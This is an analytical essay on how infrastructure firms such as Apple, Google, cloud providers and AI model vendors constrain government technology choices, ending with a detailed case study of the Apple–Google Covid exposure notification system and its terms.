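# Private Infrastructure Providers as De Facto Regulators of Public Technology Policy

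## What infrastructure providers are and what they control

Governments now deliver many services through software, much of which runs on technology that private companies own. A patient's vaccination record may be stored in an Amazon data centre and viewed on a phone that runs Google's operating system. A company is an *infrastructure provider* when other organisations must use its operating system, app store, cloud, AI model or computing power to deliver their own services.

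Infrastructure providers write general rules for their customers, including governments. Occasionally, such a rule settles a matter that a government considered its own to decide. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, several countries gave up their own designs for Covid contact-tracing apps in 2020 and adopted the one that Apple and Google supported. A *de facto regulator* is a company whose rules bind public bodies in this way, although no law gives it authority over them.

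Suppose a health ministry wants a phone app that lets patients book appointments, look up their vaccinations and ask an AI assistant about symptoms. The ministry can write the app, but the app depends on an operating system, an app store, a cloud, an AI model and the chips that run the model, all of which belong to others.

### The operating system and the app store

An operating system is the software that connects a phone's hardware to its apps. Apple's iOS runs on every iPhone, and Google's Android runs on nearly all other phones. According to the *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Apple's Mobile Platform* (2025) by the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the operating system controls a phone's appearance, speed and security, and determines which software can run on it. Because Apple develops iOS, it sets the terms for every app that runs there.

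Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) gives these shares of smartphone sales for July to September 2026:

| Market | Android | iOS | HarmonyOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| United States | 46% | 54% | – |
| China | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| India | 92% | 8% | – |

HarmonyOS is made by the Chinese company Huawei, which sells it mainly in China. Phone sales swing with each new iPhone, so the number of devices in use is a better guide to whom a ministry can reach. In the UK, the CMA puts Apple at 50–60% of phones and tablets and Google at 40–50%. Google has looser control over its share than Apple does. Google, which called the CMA's decision "disproportionate and unwarranted", points out that anyone can customise Android free of charge and that 1,300 manufacturers make phones with it.

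A person buying a phone can choose between Apple and Google, though the CMA (2025) found that British users are unlikely to switch from one to the other. The ministry has to satisfy both companies, because roughly half of its patients carry an iPhone and half an Android phone, and a public service cannot exclude either group. A good relationship with Google gives the ministry no leverage over Apple.

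In the UK, an app can reach an iPhone only through Apple's App Store, because Apple permits neither rival stores nor direct downloads. Android allows both, but the CMA's *Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services* (2026) describes Google's Play Store as "by far the main distribution channel" for Android. Google says that most Android users do download apps from a rival store or a developer's website. Both can be true, since someone who once installed a game from a website may still get every other app from the Play Store. A ministry that needs to reach older people who may be put off by security warnings will plan to use the Play Store.

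A website would avoid both stores but lose access to some phone functions. It would still depend on Apple to some extent, because every browser on the iPhone must use Apple's WebKit engine, which turns a page's code into what appears on the screen. The CMA has listed removing that requirement among its next pieces of work.

### The cloud, the AI model and the chips

The ministry stores and processes appointments and records in the data centres of a cloud company, which rents out storage and computing time. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) puts worldwide spending on such services at $168 billion for the third quarter of 2026, using data from Synergy Research Group. Amazon took 26% of that spending, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Alibaba and Oracle 4% each.

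That market is less concentrated than the one for phones. The ministry is also in a better position there because it needs only one cloud and can compare offers before it signs. After that, switching providers is harder, because moving years of records and rewriting the software around them takes time and money, and patients expect the app to keep working in the meantime.

The AI assistant depends on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on a great deal of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the main sellers of the most capable models. The ministry reaches such a model through an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that lets one program use another company's software. When a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her other tablets, the app sends the question to the model company's servers, together with a key that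 identifies the ministry's account. The servers run the model and send back the answer. The ministry never holds a copy of the model, so the assistant can answer only as long as the company accepts the key.

Some developers, including Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China, release open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's parameters, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves, and run the model without the developer's permission for each use. If the ministry runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer cannot switch the assistant off, but the ministry has to run, secure and check the model itself.

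This makes concentration harder to express in one number for models than for phones or clouds. Haranas reports that Synergy's ranking includes Anthropic at 2% and OpenAI at around 1%, but the ranking counts them as sellers of cloud infrastructure, so those figures don't measure how many assistants run on their models.

All of these models need specialised chips, and a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI found that Google held the most, largely in chips it designed. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most developers of the most advanced models do not own the chips they use to train and run them. A ministry that signs with an AI company may therefore also depend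 on a cloud company it has no contract with.

Google has a product at each of these layers: Android, the Play Store, Google Cloud, the Gemini models and its own AI chips. A dispute over one product need not affect the others, but a ministry that buys several of them has fewer alternatives if its relationship with Google breaks down.

### Four means of constraining a customer

A provider can enforce its rules on a customer through technical limits in the software, contract terms, review before release, and suspension afterwards.

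Technical limits are the hardest to contest. A phone app depends on the commands, or APIs, that the operating system offers it. Apple's developer contract lists dozens of them, including several that a health ministry would want for reading health data that the user keeps on the phone, verifying age or identity, and sending text messages in critical situations. Apple decides which of these exist. Access to the iPhone's chip for near-field communication (NFC), the short-range radio behind tap-to-pay, is currently in dispute. In October 2026 the CMA consulted on a requirement that Apple open the chip to developers on fair and non-discriminatory terms, partly because the chip can also be used for digital identity and digital keys. A ministry that wants patients to check in at a clinic by tapping their phones on a reader can offer this to iPhone owners only as far as Apple gives its app access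 to the chip.

Contracts work differently, because a customer can break them and take the risk. The *terms of service* are the contract that sets the conditions for using a provider's product, including when the provider may suspend access. The *usage policy*, or acceptable-use policy, is the part of those terms that lists forbidden uses. Large customers can sometimes negotiate their own terms with cloud and AI companies. Others, which can include public bodies, accept the standard text with a click. Apple's contract allows a representative to press "Agree" on behalf of an "agency, instrumentality, or department of the federal government", as it does for a company or a school.

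A provider can also change its standard terms after a customer has built on them. Apple's contract for app developers who use its AI model requires them to follow a separate list of acceptable-use requirements, which Apple may update from time to time. If an AI company added a ban on individual dosage advice without a clinician's review, the ministry would have to remove that feature from its assistant, even though the model could still provide it.

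Review lets the provider decide whether an app can launch. A ministry submits its app to Apple, and if Apple selects it, Apple digitally signs the app and puts it in the store. Apple's contract allows other routes onto the iPhone, such as beta testing and installation on a limited number of registered devices, but none would reach a whole population. Apple also reviews new versions, so a ministry that needs to correct its vaccination schedule during an outbreak may have to wait while a reviewer asks why the app requests the patient's location.

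The CMA found that many developers do not trust Apple and Google to follow their own review procedures. It has since accepted commitments from both companies to review apps fairly and objectively, explain rejections and hear appeals. The commitments cover app developers in general, including government ministries, but both companies keep the power to reject apps.

Providers can suspend a service that people already use. A cloud company can close an account, an app store can remove an app, and an AI company can stop accepting a customer's key. The ministry's assistant might stop working because an automated filter at the AI company has classed a run of questions about overdoses as misuse. The ability to suspend customers gives a provider some influence even if it never does so, because a ministry that cannot manage a week without the service has a strong reason to give way in a dispute it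 would otherwise fight.

### Why governments rent these layers

With phones, the plainest reason is that rich, experienced companies tried to build alternatives and failed. *Appendix A*, the data annex to the CMA's parallel decision on Google, documents their decline. Symbian, the system on Nokia's phones, ran 35% of the smartphones in use worldwide in 2009 and 1% by 2015. BlackBerry reached 37% of British smartphones in 2011, then declined as Android grew. Microsoft's Windows never got past 3% in the UK, and Samsung also gave up its own system.

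A network effect is part of the explanation, since developers write apps for the systems that have users, and users buy the phones that have the apps. A government that launched its own phone system would have to attract both, probably with only its own population as a market. Huawei managed it with HarmonyOS, but it was already a giant phone maker and had China to sell to. The CMA judged AI unlikely to end the market power of Apple or Google within the five years that its decision covers, which run to October 2030.

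The obstacle for clouds and chips is money. The cloud market has doubled in two years, according to the Synergy analyst whom Haranas quotes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in it. A health ministry needs a tiny fraction of this computing power, and renting that much usually costs less than building it.

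Still, a state can replace a commercial cloud or AI model with its own, which it cannot do with iOS and Android because its citizens have already bought the phones. It could run an open-weight model in its own data centre, though it would have to find the engineers, would probably pay more, and might have to settle for a weaker assistant. To that extent, depending on a commercial cloud or model is a decision about price and quality, which a government could reverse if it cared enough.

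Governments' own capacity also matters, because a body that has bought in its services for years will find it hard to start producing them. Chatham House discusses the British contact-tracing app in the context of a decade of public health cuts from 2010, during which central provision, often through private contractors, replaced local teams. This evidence supports the point only loosely, since it concerns health workers more than software engineers.

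This usually causes no trouble, because the ministry wants nothing that its providers forbid. Difficult cases arise when a government has made a lawful decision about its own service and a provider's rule conflicts with it. When does the provider's rule prevail, and should it ever? How far does the answer for phones, app stores and clouds apply to the companies that sell access to advanced AI models and to the computing power behind them?

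## When a supplier's rule amounts to regulating a government

Suppose parliament passes a law that lets the health ministry's AI assistant recommend doses of common medicines to individual patients. The usage policy of the company that supplies the AI forbids individual dosage advice unless a clinician reviews it, and the ministry cannot afford to have a clinician review every answer. The ministry asks for an exemption, and the company refuses. The ministry launches the assistant without the feature, and a parent who wants to know how much ibuprofen to give a child still phones a pharmacist.

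In this invented case the AI company has acted as a de facto regulator of the ministry. That description fits when five conditions hold:

1. The government made a lawful choice.
2. The provider controls something that the choice needs.
3. No substitute exists at a tolerable cost.
4. The provider applies a general rule and is not merely declining one sale.
5. The outcome changes because of the rule.

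An *override* occurs when a government drops or changes a lawful policy choice because of a provider's rule, as the ministry did here.

The government's choice has to be lawful because a provider that blocks an illegal plan does not reduce public authority. If the medicines law still required a pharmacist to approve each dose, the company's ban would only repeat a requirement the ministry already had to meet. A lawful choice can be a bad one, but whether a company may justifiably block it is a separate question. When lawfulness is disputed, a court may take years to rule on a measure that a provider blocks in a day, so it seems reasonable to treat the choice as lawful until a court or competent regulator finds otherwise.

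A provider's rule amounts to regulating a government only if the provider controls the disputed feature. The AI company can stop its model from giving doses, but it does not control a dosage table that the ministry's pharmacists write and the app displays without using the model.

Whether a substitute exists is a matter of degree. Suppose every leading AI company has the same ban, and the open-weight models the ministry tested get one dose in fifty wrong. The ministry could use one of them, but some patients would take the wrong dose. How much harm is tolerable depends on how much the feature is worth to the government.

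A general rule covers a class of customers or uses. The AI company bars hospitals, start-ups and ministries alike from offering unreviewed dosage advice, much as a medicines regulator would. Officials can read such a rule in advance, so much of its effect may go unrecorded, because a ministry that knows about the ban may never propose the feature.

Finally, the rule has to change what the government does. If the ministry had already dropped dosage advice because its own doctors objected, the ban would not have affected its decision. The best evidence of what a government would otherwise have done is material from before the conflict, such as a prototype, a budget or a published plan. Ministers' later statements are weaker evidence, because a minister whose project has failed has a reason to blame a foreign company.

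Other writers define government more broadly. Pasquale's *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty* (LPE Project, 2017) cites the American legal scholar Robert Lee Hale, for whom government exists wherever some people can give others orders and penalise them for disobeying. By that definition, a strict employer governs its staff. The five conditions cover only the much rarer case in which the party that must obey is itself a government.

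### Cases that resemble regulation

Changing one fact at a time in the ministry's story shows where the boundaries lie.

Suppose the AI company has no ban on dosage advice but lobbies against the law, paying for a study of dosing errors and persuading parliament to repeal it. The feature still disappears, but parliament made the decision and can reverse it without asking the company.

Tusikov's *Transnational non-state regulatory regimes* (2017) uses the term "structural authority" both for a company's ability to sway governments by threatening to move investment or jobs and for its control over access to a market. Only control over access can amount to de facto regulation here. When Amazon invited cities to compete for its second headquarters, Chicago offered to let it keep $1.32 billion of the income tax that its own workers would pay, according to Pasquale. Amazon clearly had power over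 Chicago, but the city could have stayed out of the contest and kept running its services as before.

Suppose a committee of software firms and hospitals agrees on a technical standard for the format of electronic prescriptions, but the ministry prefers its own format. The ministry can still use it, although some pharmacies' software will not read its prescriptions. That is a real drawback, but nobody can switch the ministry's format off. If an app store rejects every health app that lacks the committee's format, however, the store has turned the standard into its own rule.

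An AI company might decline the health ministry's contract because the price is too low or none of its staff speak the language. This is an ordinary refusal to sell. The company has not told the ministry how to design an assistant, and another supplier can take the work. Even a hostile refusal may fall short of regulation. If the company's founder closes the account because he or she dislikes the health minister, there is no rule the ministry can follow to get it back. But if the company turns away every ministry that plans to offer dosage advice, it is applying a rule, even if it has not written one down.

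A supplier may say that what a government wants is technically impossible. Suppose the ministry wants its app to confirm that a patient is over 18 without receiving her name, and the phone maker replies that the phone's digital identity card can only be shown whole. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig gave a reason to distrust such answers in his 2000 essay *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*. He argued that software and hardware regulate people's behaviour online, and that people choose how: "the code is not fixed". One of his examples was the choice between a digital certificate that proves a single fact about its holder and one that reveals everything it contains. Engineers can build either, so the phone maker has made a design decision.

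If the ministry wanted the phone to measure blood sugar and the phone had no sensor for it, the limit would come from the hardware rather than a rule. Many limits are partly technical and partly the provider's choice. A function may be possible but drain the battery, for example, and the phone maker then decides how much battery life the function is worth. It helps to check whether the provider's own apps already do what the company says is impossible, and whether a software update alone could allow it.

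Lessig also described code that constrains governments without any company imposing a rule. The internet's basic protocols pass data along without identifying the sender or the content. This made it hard for Germany to act against Nazi speech online, and there was no provider it could ask for an exemption.

**Informal government pressure on companies.** Suppose a minister in the AI company's home country phones its chief executive and hints at an investigation unless the company bans dosage advice. The company then adds the ban to its usage policy without mentioning the call. The ban looks like the company's own idea to the health ministry, which is in another country.

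Tusikov's dissertation, *Chokepoints*, examined eight nominally voluntary agreements from 2010 to 2013 under which companies such as Google and PayPal acted against websites that sold counterfeit goods. Tusikov found that officials, working with trademark and copyright owners, had coerced the companies to varying degrees. In a review of the book *Chokepoints*, Bannerman (2019) recounts that the City of London Police threatened payment companies with money laundering charges. The companies also acted partly because they shared some financial and reputational interests with the brands. Still, anyone who read only the companies' published policies would have wrongly concluded that the companies were mainly responsible for the rules.

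### Own, delegated and foreign rules

Suppose a cloud company suspends a ministry's account for "a breach of our terms". How the ministry should respond depends on the source of the rule it allegedly broke.

The rule may be an *own rule*, one that the provider made itself. For example, a cloud company may suspend a ministry's account because an engineer there ran a security test on the company's servers without giving the notice it requires. The company can restore the account within hours if it wants to. The ministry can apologise, negotiate an exemption, move to a rival that allows such tests, or ask parliament to outlaw the rule.

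A *delegated rule* is one that a provider enforces because the government with authority over the matter requires it to. Suppose a country's privacy regulator has ordered cloud companies to suspend any account that leaks patient data, and a ministry's account has leaked some. The cloud company cannot waive the order, so the ministry has to take its case to the regulator or to a court. This is not de facto regulation, because the law allows the regulator to bind the ministry and authorises the company to carry out the order.

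Lawyers have long studied such arrangements. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), Kraakman asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they could prevent but neither commit nor mainly profit from. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Van Loo writes in *The New Gatekeepers* that regulators now require large companies to write inspection rights into their contracts and to punish the violations they find. Van Loo thinks this gives regulators with small budgets a promising tool, but warns that a badly designed version would create "unaccountable authority".

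A *foreign rule* is one that the provider enforces on one government or its public bodies because another government requires it. Suppose the cloud company's home country has imposed sanctions on the health ministry. The company would break the law at home by restoring the account, so complaining to it achieves little. Moving to a rival from the same country does not help either, because it must obey the same law. The ministry needs a provider outside that country's reach, or its country's foreign minister has to negotiate with the government that imposed the sanctions.

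*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a government gains such reach. The same network effects that protect iOS and Android from newcomers tend to concentrate other networks around a few hubs. A state with jurisdiction over a hub, and the right domestic laws and agencies, can use the hub to gather information about others (the "panopticon effect") or to cut them off (the "chokepoint effect"). That reach can extend beyond the state's own companies. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have had no presence in America. A cloud company from a third country might therefore refuse the ministry as well.

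A foreign government's rule can meet all five conditions, because no law in the ministry's own country gives the provider authority over the ministry. But the provider is carrying out that government's decision, so blaming the provider alone would overlook the government its power comes from.

A supplier's rule can also combine a government's requirements with the supplier's own choices. Suppose the sanctions covered only the health minister's personal account, but the cloud company suspended the whole ministry to be safe. Suspending everyone except the minister was then the company's choice, not a requirement of the foreign rule. Vague laws also leave part of the decision to the supplier. If the privacy regulator's order covers only "serious" leaks, the cloud company has to decide what counts as serious.

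In *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) model regulation as a relationship between a regulator, a target and an intermediary. Regulators use intermediaries for their skills, access to the target, independence or legitimacy. But an intermediary that has to interpret a rule extensively may become a second regulator, whether or not anyone intended it.

Lytton, who applied the model to food safety, goes further. In his view, many food safety standards emerge from dealings among numerous organisations, and crediting them to any one authoritative rule-maker is misleading. If that holds for technology too, some rules will have no clear origin, and classifying them as own, delegated or foreign will depend on how much each party contributed.

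If a provider applies a rule in countries where no law requires it, the rule is at least partly the provider's own. If a provider suspends a customer while rivals under the same law keep serving similar ones, the law probably did not require the suspension.

### When a government gives in

Whether a rule prevails depends on what it would cost the government to resist. A government that wants its own design despite the provider's rule can do without the provider or force the provider to comply. The *exit cost* is what it loses in money, time and performance by doing without the provider. The *compulsion cost* is what it loses by forcing the provider to comply, through law, courts or sanctions. A sensible government would choose the cheaper route, and it accepts the provider's design when

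V(own design) − min(exit cost, compulsion cost) < V(provider's design)

where V is the value of a design to the government and "min" means the lower of the two costs. All the numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The assistant is worth 100 to the ministry with dosage advice and 70 without it.

| Invented case | Exit cost | Compulsion cost | Own design after costs | Provider's design | What the ministry does |
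| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both routes expensive | 50 | 60 | 50 | 70 | Accepts |
| Cheap exit | 20 | 60 | 80 | 70 | Goes its own way |
| Cheap compulsion | 50 | 20 | 80 | 70 | Forces the provider |

When both routes are expensive, the ministry ends up with 70. That is 30 less than it would have without the rule, but 20 more than if it had left the provider.

The ministry accepts the rule whenever exit and compulsion would each cost more than 30, the difference in value between the two designs. A substitute therefore has a "tolerable cost" if it costs less than the provider's rule. Providers should also win small disputes more easily than large ones. The ministry will accept a rule that costs it 5 if exit and compulsion each cost 6, but it may leave at great expense if a rule wrecks the whole service.

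Whether an authority can force a supplier to change its rule matters as much as whether the customer has an alternative. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries the messages that banks use to instruct one another to make payments. Farrell and Newman recount that it refused to admit the French postal operator La Poste because La Poste was not a traditional bank. La Poste had no comparable network to turn to. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly position, and SWIFT had to open its network. The rule fell because the Commission had power over SWIFT and was willing to use it. A small country facing a provider on another continent may have no such authority to call on.

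That victory also made SWIFT harder for anyone to leave, because opening it to more institutions led more of them to join and depend on it. Forcing a provider to comply can settle a dispute, but it can also make it harder for users to leave the provider if another dispute arises.

The model also leaves out many things, including uncertainty about the cost of leaving. Suppose the ministry thinks that leaving will cost either 20 or 80, with equal odds. The expected cost is 50, so it accepts the provider's design and gets 70. A pilot project could reveal the true cost before the ministry decides. It would then leave if the cost were 20, which is worth 80, and accept if the cost were 80, which is worth 70. The average outcome is 75, so a pilot is worth up to 5. A government that never tests an alternative will sometimes accept a provider's design when leaving would have been better.

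Repeated disputes can also change whether the ministry should leave. If it expects two disputes of this kind and bears the exit cost of 50 only once, its own designs are worth 200 − 50 = 150 in total, against 140 for the provider's. Leaving is then the better choice, although it was not for a single dispute. The provider can make the same calculation and may soften its rule to keep the customer. But if a government has given in once, the provider may expect it to do so again.

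Public opinion affects these values. If patients trust the AI company's caution more than the ministry's judgement, fewer of them will use the dosage feature, and the ministry's own design may be worth 80 instead of 100. Even an exit cost of 20 is then too high, because 80 − 20 is less than 70. Anger at a foreign company could instead raise the value of the ministry's design.

The model also treats the government as one decision-maker. In practice, a health ministry may want to fight the supplier's rule while the finance ministry refuses to fund the effort, and several governments may act together to share the burden of compelling the supplier.

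### Whose power it is

The writers who supply these ideas agree that companies can make other people follow rules. They disagree about who is in charge.

Pasquale argues that private firms take over the state's functions when it retreats, and that large platforms increasingly set the terms on which others trade instead of merely participating in their markets. He calls this "functional sovereignty", meaning that a company rules over an activity, such as shopping or letting rooms, as a state rules over a territory. His account best fits the rules that suppliers write themselves, but most of his examples concern merchants and consumers. Buyers who take a complaint to Amazon instead of a small claims court show that a company can replace a public service, but not that it can overrule a government that wants to act.

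Farrell and Newman argue that states hold the power. In their account, businesses built centralised networks for commercial reasons and inadvertently gave leverage to the governments with jurisdiction over them. This explains rules imposed by foreign governments well, but it explains less when a company blocks another country's ministry for its own reasons and the company's home government has no interest in the matter.

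Tusikov's evidence supports both views in part. Her 2017 chapter distinguishes between companies that regulate on their own authority, often through contracts, and those that exercise power a state has delegated to them. In her study of the counterfeiting agreements, she found that the American government was their main architect. But she also concluded that large companies had gained significant influence over which new technologies succeed. A government that recruits a company as an enforcer may leave the company with tools it can later use for its own ends.

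They also differ on how far governments can change the arrangement. Lessig was fairly hopeful because people write the code, so the public can demand a say in what it does. Farrell and Newman are more pessimistic about anyone without jurisdiction over a hub. They reject political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's view that such imbalances tend to fade as new connections form. SWIFT's history supports them, since the network grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

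But a hub's strength does not guarantee that one state will keep the advantage. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought the United States could use the internet to gather information but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off. In their 2025 article *The Weaponized World Economy*, they wrote that the United States had exploited chokepoints in finance, information and technology for two decades and now faced rivals with chokepoints of their own.

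## How Apple and Google's exposure notification system settled the design of contact-tracing apps

In spring 2020 many health ministries wanted an app that would warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Such an app could match contacts on a central server or on people's own phones. Apple and Google supported only matching on phones, and the iPhone's limit on Bluetooth use made other apps work badly.

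Contact tracers usually phone patients and ask whom they have met. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer et al., 2020) explained why this method could not keep up with Covid. Interviews need many trained staff, and patients cannot name strangers who sat beside them on a bus. About half of all transmission happened before the infected person had symptoms, so late warnings were much less useful.

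A phone with a tracing app broadcasts a number, called an identifier, over Bluetooth and stores the identifiers it receives from other phones. Signal strength gives a rough idea of the distance between phones. An app typically counts a contact as risky if two phones were within one or two metres of each other for 10 to 20 minutes. The identifier looks random and changes often, so that a shop cannot follow a customer by her phone's signal.

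### Matching on a server or on the phone

Suppose Ana and Ben, who do not know each other, share a table on a train, and Ben tests positive two days later.

In *centralised contact tracing*, the health authority's server creates the identifiers that phones exchange. It holds a permanent pseudonym for each user, derives short-lived identifiers from it and sends them to the user's phone. If Ana and Ben sit near each other on a train, their phones record each other's identifiers. When Ben tests positive and agrees to share his data, his phone uploads the identifiers it *received*, with the time and length of each contact. The server created these identifiers, so it can trace each one to a pseudonym. It finds Ana's and warns her.

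In *decentralised contact tracing*, each phone creates its own identifiers. When Ben tests positive, his phone uploads the identifiers it *sent*, or the keys that produce them. Every other phone regularly downloads the list of uploads and compares it with the identifiers in its memory. Ana's phone finds a match and warns her. This design still needs a server, but only to pass on the list.

A health authority learns far more from the centralised design. It can see that Ana was at risk and how long she sat near Ben. By combining many patients' uploads, it can map who met whom and when, including people who never tested positive. The map contains pseudonyms, but Troncoso and colleagues warn that such data is easy to re-identify. Hoepman's *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework* (2020) reports that the authorities could recover the phone numbers of people using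 Singapore's TraceTogether app.

Epidemiologists could have used some of this information to check how many of the people who received warnings later fell ill, and to adjust the threshold for a warning. In the decentralised design, the authority does not know that Ana received a warning unless she gets in touch.

The decentralised design also has a privacy weakness, because everyone can download Ben's keys. A technically skilled neighbour who logged every identifier with the time and place could work out that Ben was infected. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) reports the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay's argument that decentralisation opens new attacks on privacy. Troncoso and colleagues concede that centralised designs do better at hiding when and how often a user met a patient. But the neighbour can expose only patients whose phones came within range, whereas a central server holds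 data on much of the population. Hoepman notes that Singapore later announced that its police could use contact-tracing data in criminal investigations, which gives some support to the fear of central databases.

This disagreement split Europe's researchers. A consortium called PEPP-PT (Pan-European Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing) proposed a centralised system and had considerable support among European policymakers. Some of its academics, led by Carmela Troncoso of the Swiss university EPFL, broke away and published a decentralised alternative, DP-3T, on 3 April 2020. The French and German research institutes Inria and Fraunhofer AISEC then proposed ROBERT, a centralised design in which patients would upload their contacts through an anonymous network so that the server could not link the contacts to the patient. The DP-3T team replied that the server could still reconstruct patients'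 contacts.

DP-3T also had allies in public institutions. *Supplementary Written Evidence* (Lynskey and Veale, 2020), submitted to a British parliamentary committee, cited a European Parliament resolution that demanded decentralised storage and a statement by the EU's data protection authorities that decentralisation better fitted the law's data minimisation principle. Veale had helped design DP-3T, so he was not a neutral witness. Neither document banned central servers, so they remained lawful.

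Apple and Google announced their own system on 10 April, a week after DP-3T's first release. It was also decentralised, and Troncoso and colleagues describe it as almost the same as one of their three designs.

### The iPhone's Bluetooth limit

A tracing app has to keep broadcasting while the phone is locked. Ordinary iPhone apps could not do this reliably, and the problem was several years old. *Using Bluetooth Low Energy in smartphones to map social networks* (2015) reports tests in which phones detected each other in every combination except two locked iPhones. The researchers estimated that an iPhone was locked for 92% of its owner's waking day. Two iPhones would both be locked, and unable to detect each other, for about 85% of that time (0.92 × 0.92).

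According to *GoCoronaGo* (2020), which describes a tracing app of that name, a locked iPhone could scan for other phones but could not broadcast. The app therefore needed an Android phone, or an iPhone with the app open, nearby. Developers called this "Android Herd Immunity".

If half of a country's phones are iPhones and people mix at random, a quarter of all encounters are between two iPhones. Losing 85% of those would mean losing roughly 21% of all encounters, before counting any help from Android phones. The 2015 estimate is old and phone habits have changed, so the true figure could be quite different. The losses would also be uneven, since a family in which everyone has an iPhone might record almost nothing. Lynskey and Veale described a further problem with the British app's workaround. A nearby Android phone could "wake" two locked iPhones, but if its owner arrived at the end of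 a long meeting, the app would record a short one.

*Do we need a Contact Tracing App?* (2020) describes Apple's limit as a privacy feature that stops apps from constantly tracking people. Contact-tracing apps do roughly that kind of tracking. The paper states that Apple could probably remove the limit for Covid apps.

France asked Apple to lift its restrictions on iPhone Bluetooth. The French digital minister, Cédric O, told Bloomberg he wanted a "sovereign European health solution" tied to the country's health system, according to MacRumors' *France Wants Apple to Lift iPhone Bluetooth Restrictions*. Ministers had raised the matter with Apple but made no progress. An Apple spokesperson referred Bloomberg to the company's earlier statement about its system with Google.

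Apple then lifted the limit, but only for the exposure notification system. From iOS 13.5, an iPhone could exchange identifiers in the background if the user had installed an app that ran on that system. A software update was enough to make this change, so the limit was a design decision. Apple had set it as a general rule years before any government wanted a tracing app.

Lynskey and Veale wrote that a decentralised design could have avoided the British app's accuracy problem, but this is true only if the app also used Apple and Google's system. *An Empirical Evaluation of Bluetooth-based Decentralized Contact Tracing in Crowds* (2020) tested a decentralised app that ran without that system, and all but one of the iPhones depended on nearby Android phones to pass on their broadcasts. Apple's Bluetooth limit was equally bad for centralised and decentralised apps. Centralised apps were at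 a disadvantage because Apple would lift the limit only for apps that used a system that matched contacts on the phone.

### From a daily key to a warning

Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) sets out the method that both companies used. Each day the phone generates a random key of 16 bytes, and it stores the keys for 14 days. From the day's key it calculates its identifiers:

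identifier = AES(HKDF(daily key), number of the current ten-minute interval)

HKDF and AES are standard cryptographic functions. HKDF derives a second key from the daily key, and AES uses the second key to encrypt the interval's number. Anyone with the daily key can recalculate that day's 144 identifiers, one for each ten-minute interval, but nobody can feasibly work back from an identifier to the key. In practice, the phone changes its identifier every 10 to 20 minutes, according to Google's *Exposure Notification FAQ*. It changes its Bluetooth address at the same time, because an unchanged address would link the old and new identifiers to one phone.

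Ben's keys stay on his phone unless he tests positive. If he does, the health authority authorises an upload, and with his consent the app sends the keys for the days when he could have infected others. Ana's phone downloads the new keys, recalculates Ben's identifiers and looks for them among those it recorded. A match counts only if her phone recorded the identifier within two hours of when Ben's phone was due to broadcast it, so someone who recorded Ben's signal and replayed it in a crowded station the next day would not cause false alarms.

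Suppose 10,000 patients each upload 14 keys:

- Download: 10,000 × 14 × 16 bytes = 2,240,000 bytes, or about 2.2 MB
- Identifiers to compare: 10,000 × 14 × 144 = 20,160,000

Each key also needs a four-byte start time, which adds about 0.6 MB. If the server sent the identifiers instead of the keys, every phone would have to download more than 320 MB.

False alarms come from the distance measurement. Hoepman calls Bluetooth signal strength "a rather poor proxy" for close contact. Accidental matches between identifiers are too unlikely to matter. Troncoso and colleagues assume, as a deliberately high estimate, that a phone records 140,000 identifiers in two weeks. Comparing those with 20 million others gives about 3 trillion pairs, but there are 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible identifiers, so the chance of even one accidental match is around 1 in 10²⁶.

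Using one key per day saves data but gives up some privacy. Once Ben has uploaded a day's key, anyone who recorded his identifiers in several places can link them and follow his movements through that day. The DP-3T team recommended a new key every two or four hours. With two-hour keys, the download in the example could grow twelvefold, to about 27 MB. A country with cheap mobile data might have accepted that, but the operating system fixed how often keys changed for everyone.

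Health authorities could decide how heavily a contact's duration or signal strength counted towards a person's risk score. But the epidemiologists behind the Swiss, Spanish, Portuguese and Estonian apps wanted to add up a person's exposure over a whole day, which early versions of the system could not do. Their apps had to query the system several times instead, which delayed warnings by up to eight hours until a later version solved the problem.

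### What the health authorities had to sign

Any authority that wanted to use the system also had to accept a contract. Google (2020) published its *Additional Terms* on 4 May.

Clause 1(a) allows only apps published by or for a government health authority, and only one per country, unless the country takes a regional approach or Google permits otherwise. Android Authority's *Google, Apple lay out strict rules for Exposure Notification API* (2020) explains that the companies wanted to spare people from choosing among dozens of apps. The limit was sensible because two people with incompatible apps cannot warn each other. But it also let Google decide whether a country's health system was regional enough to justify a second app.

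Clause 1(d) of Google's terms restricts the app to the Covid response and prohibits its use for law enforcement or "any punitive action", such as enforcing quarantine. A parliament could lawfully have decided to check by phone whether infected people stayed at home, but it could not have used this system to do so.

Clause 3(b)(iv) lets the authority keep patients' keys for 30 days, and link them to personal data only as needed to verify a positive test. Clause 3(b)(v) bars it from using the system to link specific individuals together, which rules out the map of contacts that a centralised server could build. Clause 3(c)(i) bars the app from requesting the phone's location, so the authority could not use the app to find out where infections happened. According to Android Authority, apps that already used location could keep operating, but not on this system. Confusingly, many Android users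 had to turn on their phone's location setting to use the app, but Google assured them in *An update on Exposure Notifications* that the system did not use their location.

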